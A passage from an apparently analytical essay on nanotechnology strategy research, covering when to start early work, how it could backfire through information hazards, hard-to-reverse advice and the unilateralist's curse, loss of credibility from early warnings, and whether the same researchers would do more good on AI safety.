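Cotton-Barratt's reason for starting before there are signs is that many people will get the chance to prepare for a late arrival, but only people working now can prepare for an early one. He suggests that they might assume a particular form for the technology and solve that case, instead of looking for a general solution. For example, a researcher could assume that the first nanofactory will be much like Drexler's desktop machine, and work out in detail how to stop its owners from removing its restrictions. Most of that work would be useless if the machine turned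 out differently, but if it came early, there would be no time to do the work after the first signs appeared. For a team of three, one such project seems reasonable and five would be too many.

### How early work could do harm

Snodin lists several ways in which well-meant research could backfire, the most obvious being that talk of nanofactories may interest people who want to build them. He thinks it would be fairly easy to draw more attention to the technology, because it gets so little now, and that stressing its military uses would be especially unwise. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum partly to warn about a German bomb, and it launched the British bomb project. Snodin's safeguards are to choose researchers with good judgement and to have them agree not to share work outside a trusted circle without approval. These should be enough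 while the research stays private, but they won't be once researchers start advising governments, because researchers can't explain why nanofactories need restrictions without explaining what nanofactories could do.

Strategy research can also reveal ways to build the technology. Estimating when it will arrive may require working out the steps towards it, and a good account of those steps would help developers too. Even a list of warning signs is partly a list of problems to solve. Keeping the most sensitive findings private would help, but Snodin admits that talking to people who want to speed up the technology is often very useful for strategy research. A sensible compromise is to publish indicators that any specialist would already know and hold back new ideas about how to reach them.

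Another danger is that early researchers may settle on poor concepts that later ones inherit, and secrecy makes this worse. Snodin recommends that researchers have people they can turn to for advice and criticism, but those people may share the same mistakes if they all belong to the same small circle. The older groups that worked on molecular manufacturing suffered from too little outside criticism. Definitions and general arguments don't reveal how to build the machines, so researchers should usually publish them and ask chemists and arms-control specialists to look for flaws.

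Careless advocates could put policymakers off the subject for years. The best way to avoid this is to not approach policymakers until there is something specific to ask for. Little would be lost by waiting, since Drexler himself told Beckstead that a big policy effort would be premature and have little immediate impact until more people accepted that APM was feasible.

Advice that is hard to reverse is more dangerous. A proposal may look good after a brief investigation and bad after a longer one, as Phoenix found when he changed his mind about government development. Snodin also fears that a researcher might wrongly conclude that the technology should come sooner and act on that belief. He tells researchers to keep in mind the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when several people can each take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its value is likely to take it. If each of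 five researchers has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If acting requires three of the five to agree, the chance of acting on the mistake falls to about 0.9%. The protection is weaker in practice, because colleagues influence each other's views and a determined person can ignore the vote. Researchers can reduce the remaining risk by recommending measures that a government could later undo, such as a reporting rule with an expiry date.

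Early warnings may also make later ones less believable. Hanson told AI Impacts he feared this would happen with AI. Nanotechnology has already had some of this trouble. Marblestone's impression was that futurists made catastrophic risks seem closer than they were, and that many scientists avoided the field because being associated with speculation and alarm could damage their careers. He also thinks fears of "nano-bots" and grey goo helped turn a big American research programme away from molecular manufacturing and towards small, immediate projects.

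Cotton-Barratt raises the same problem for research on early arrivals. If such work grows large and sounds confident, the people doing it may look silly if the technology doesn't arrive early, and people may then pay less attention to a later arrival, which is more likely. He thinks researchers can guard against this. Stating the odds each time would help, because someone who gives a 4–5% chance of arrival by 2040 is also saying that it probably won't happen by then. Journalists may drop the number, though, so avoiding public campaigns is a surer protection. Three people writing technical memos are unlikely to reduce public trust much, and Hanson did not object to small groups.

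### Other uses for the same people

Researchers who would be good at nanotechnology strategy could often do other important work. Snodin says he would rank nanotechnology strategy a bit below AI safety, AI governance and research on biological risks for a newcomer who seemed equally suited to all four. But he thinks there are enough people who are better suited to nanotechnology than to the alternatives. Drexler, who has spent most of his career on nanotechnology, now writes that AI is pivotal and physical technologies are secondary.

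McAleese counted about 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025. Someone who thinks nobody should work on nanotechnology strategy must believe that one more person would do more good in AI safety than the first person would do in nanotechnology strategy. There are respectable reasons to believe this, although early work in an empty field is often the most valuable.

There may be nothing useful for that first person to do. Snodin concedes that tangible interventions are "notably absent right now", and the sceptic who gave the 1 in 10,000 figure thought full-time work premature. Snodin replies that if the technology does arrive within a couple of decades, people will be glad that somebody worked on it in the early 2020s. They surely will, but people would be glad of preparations for any disaster that happened, however unlikely it had been. The argument only works if the chance of the technology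 arriving is high enough and the preparations would help, and someone who agrees with the sceptic can reasonably doubt both.

People who expect transformative AI within a few years have a case for doing no strategy research on nanotechnology yet. On their view, most early plans will be out of date before anyone needs them, and the people writing those plans could instead be helping with AI during the years that matter most. This case is weakest for someone with a doctorate in the relevant chemistry and no particular talent for work on AI. But Snodin had the ideal doctorate, in DNA nanotechnology, and still went to work on AI.
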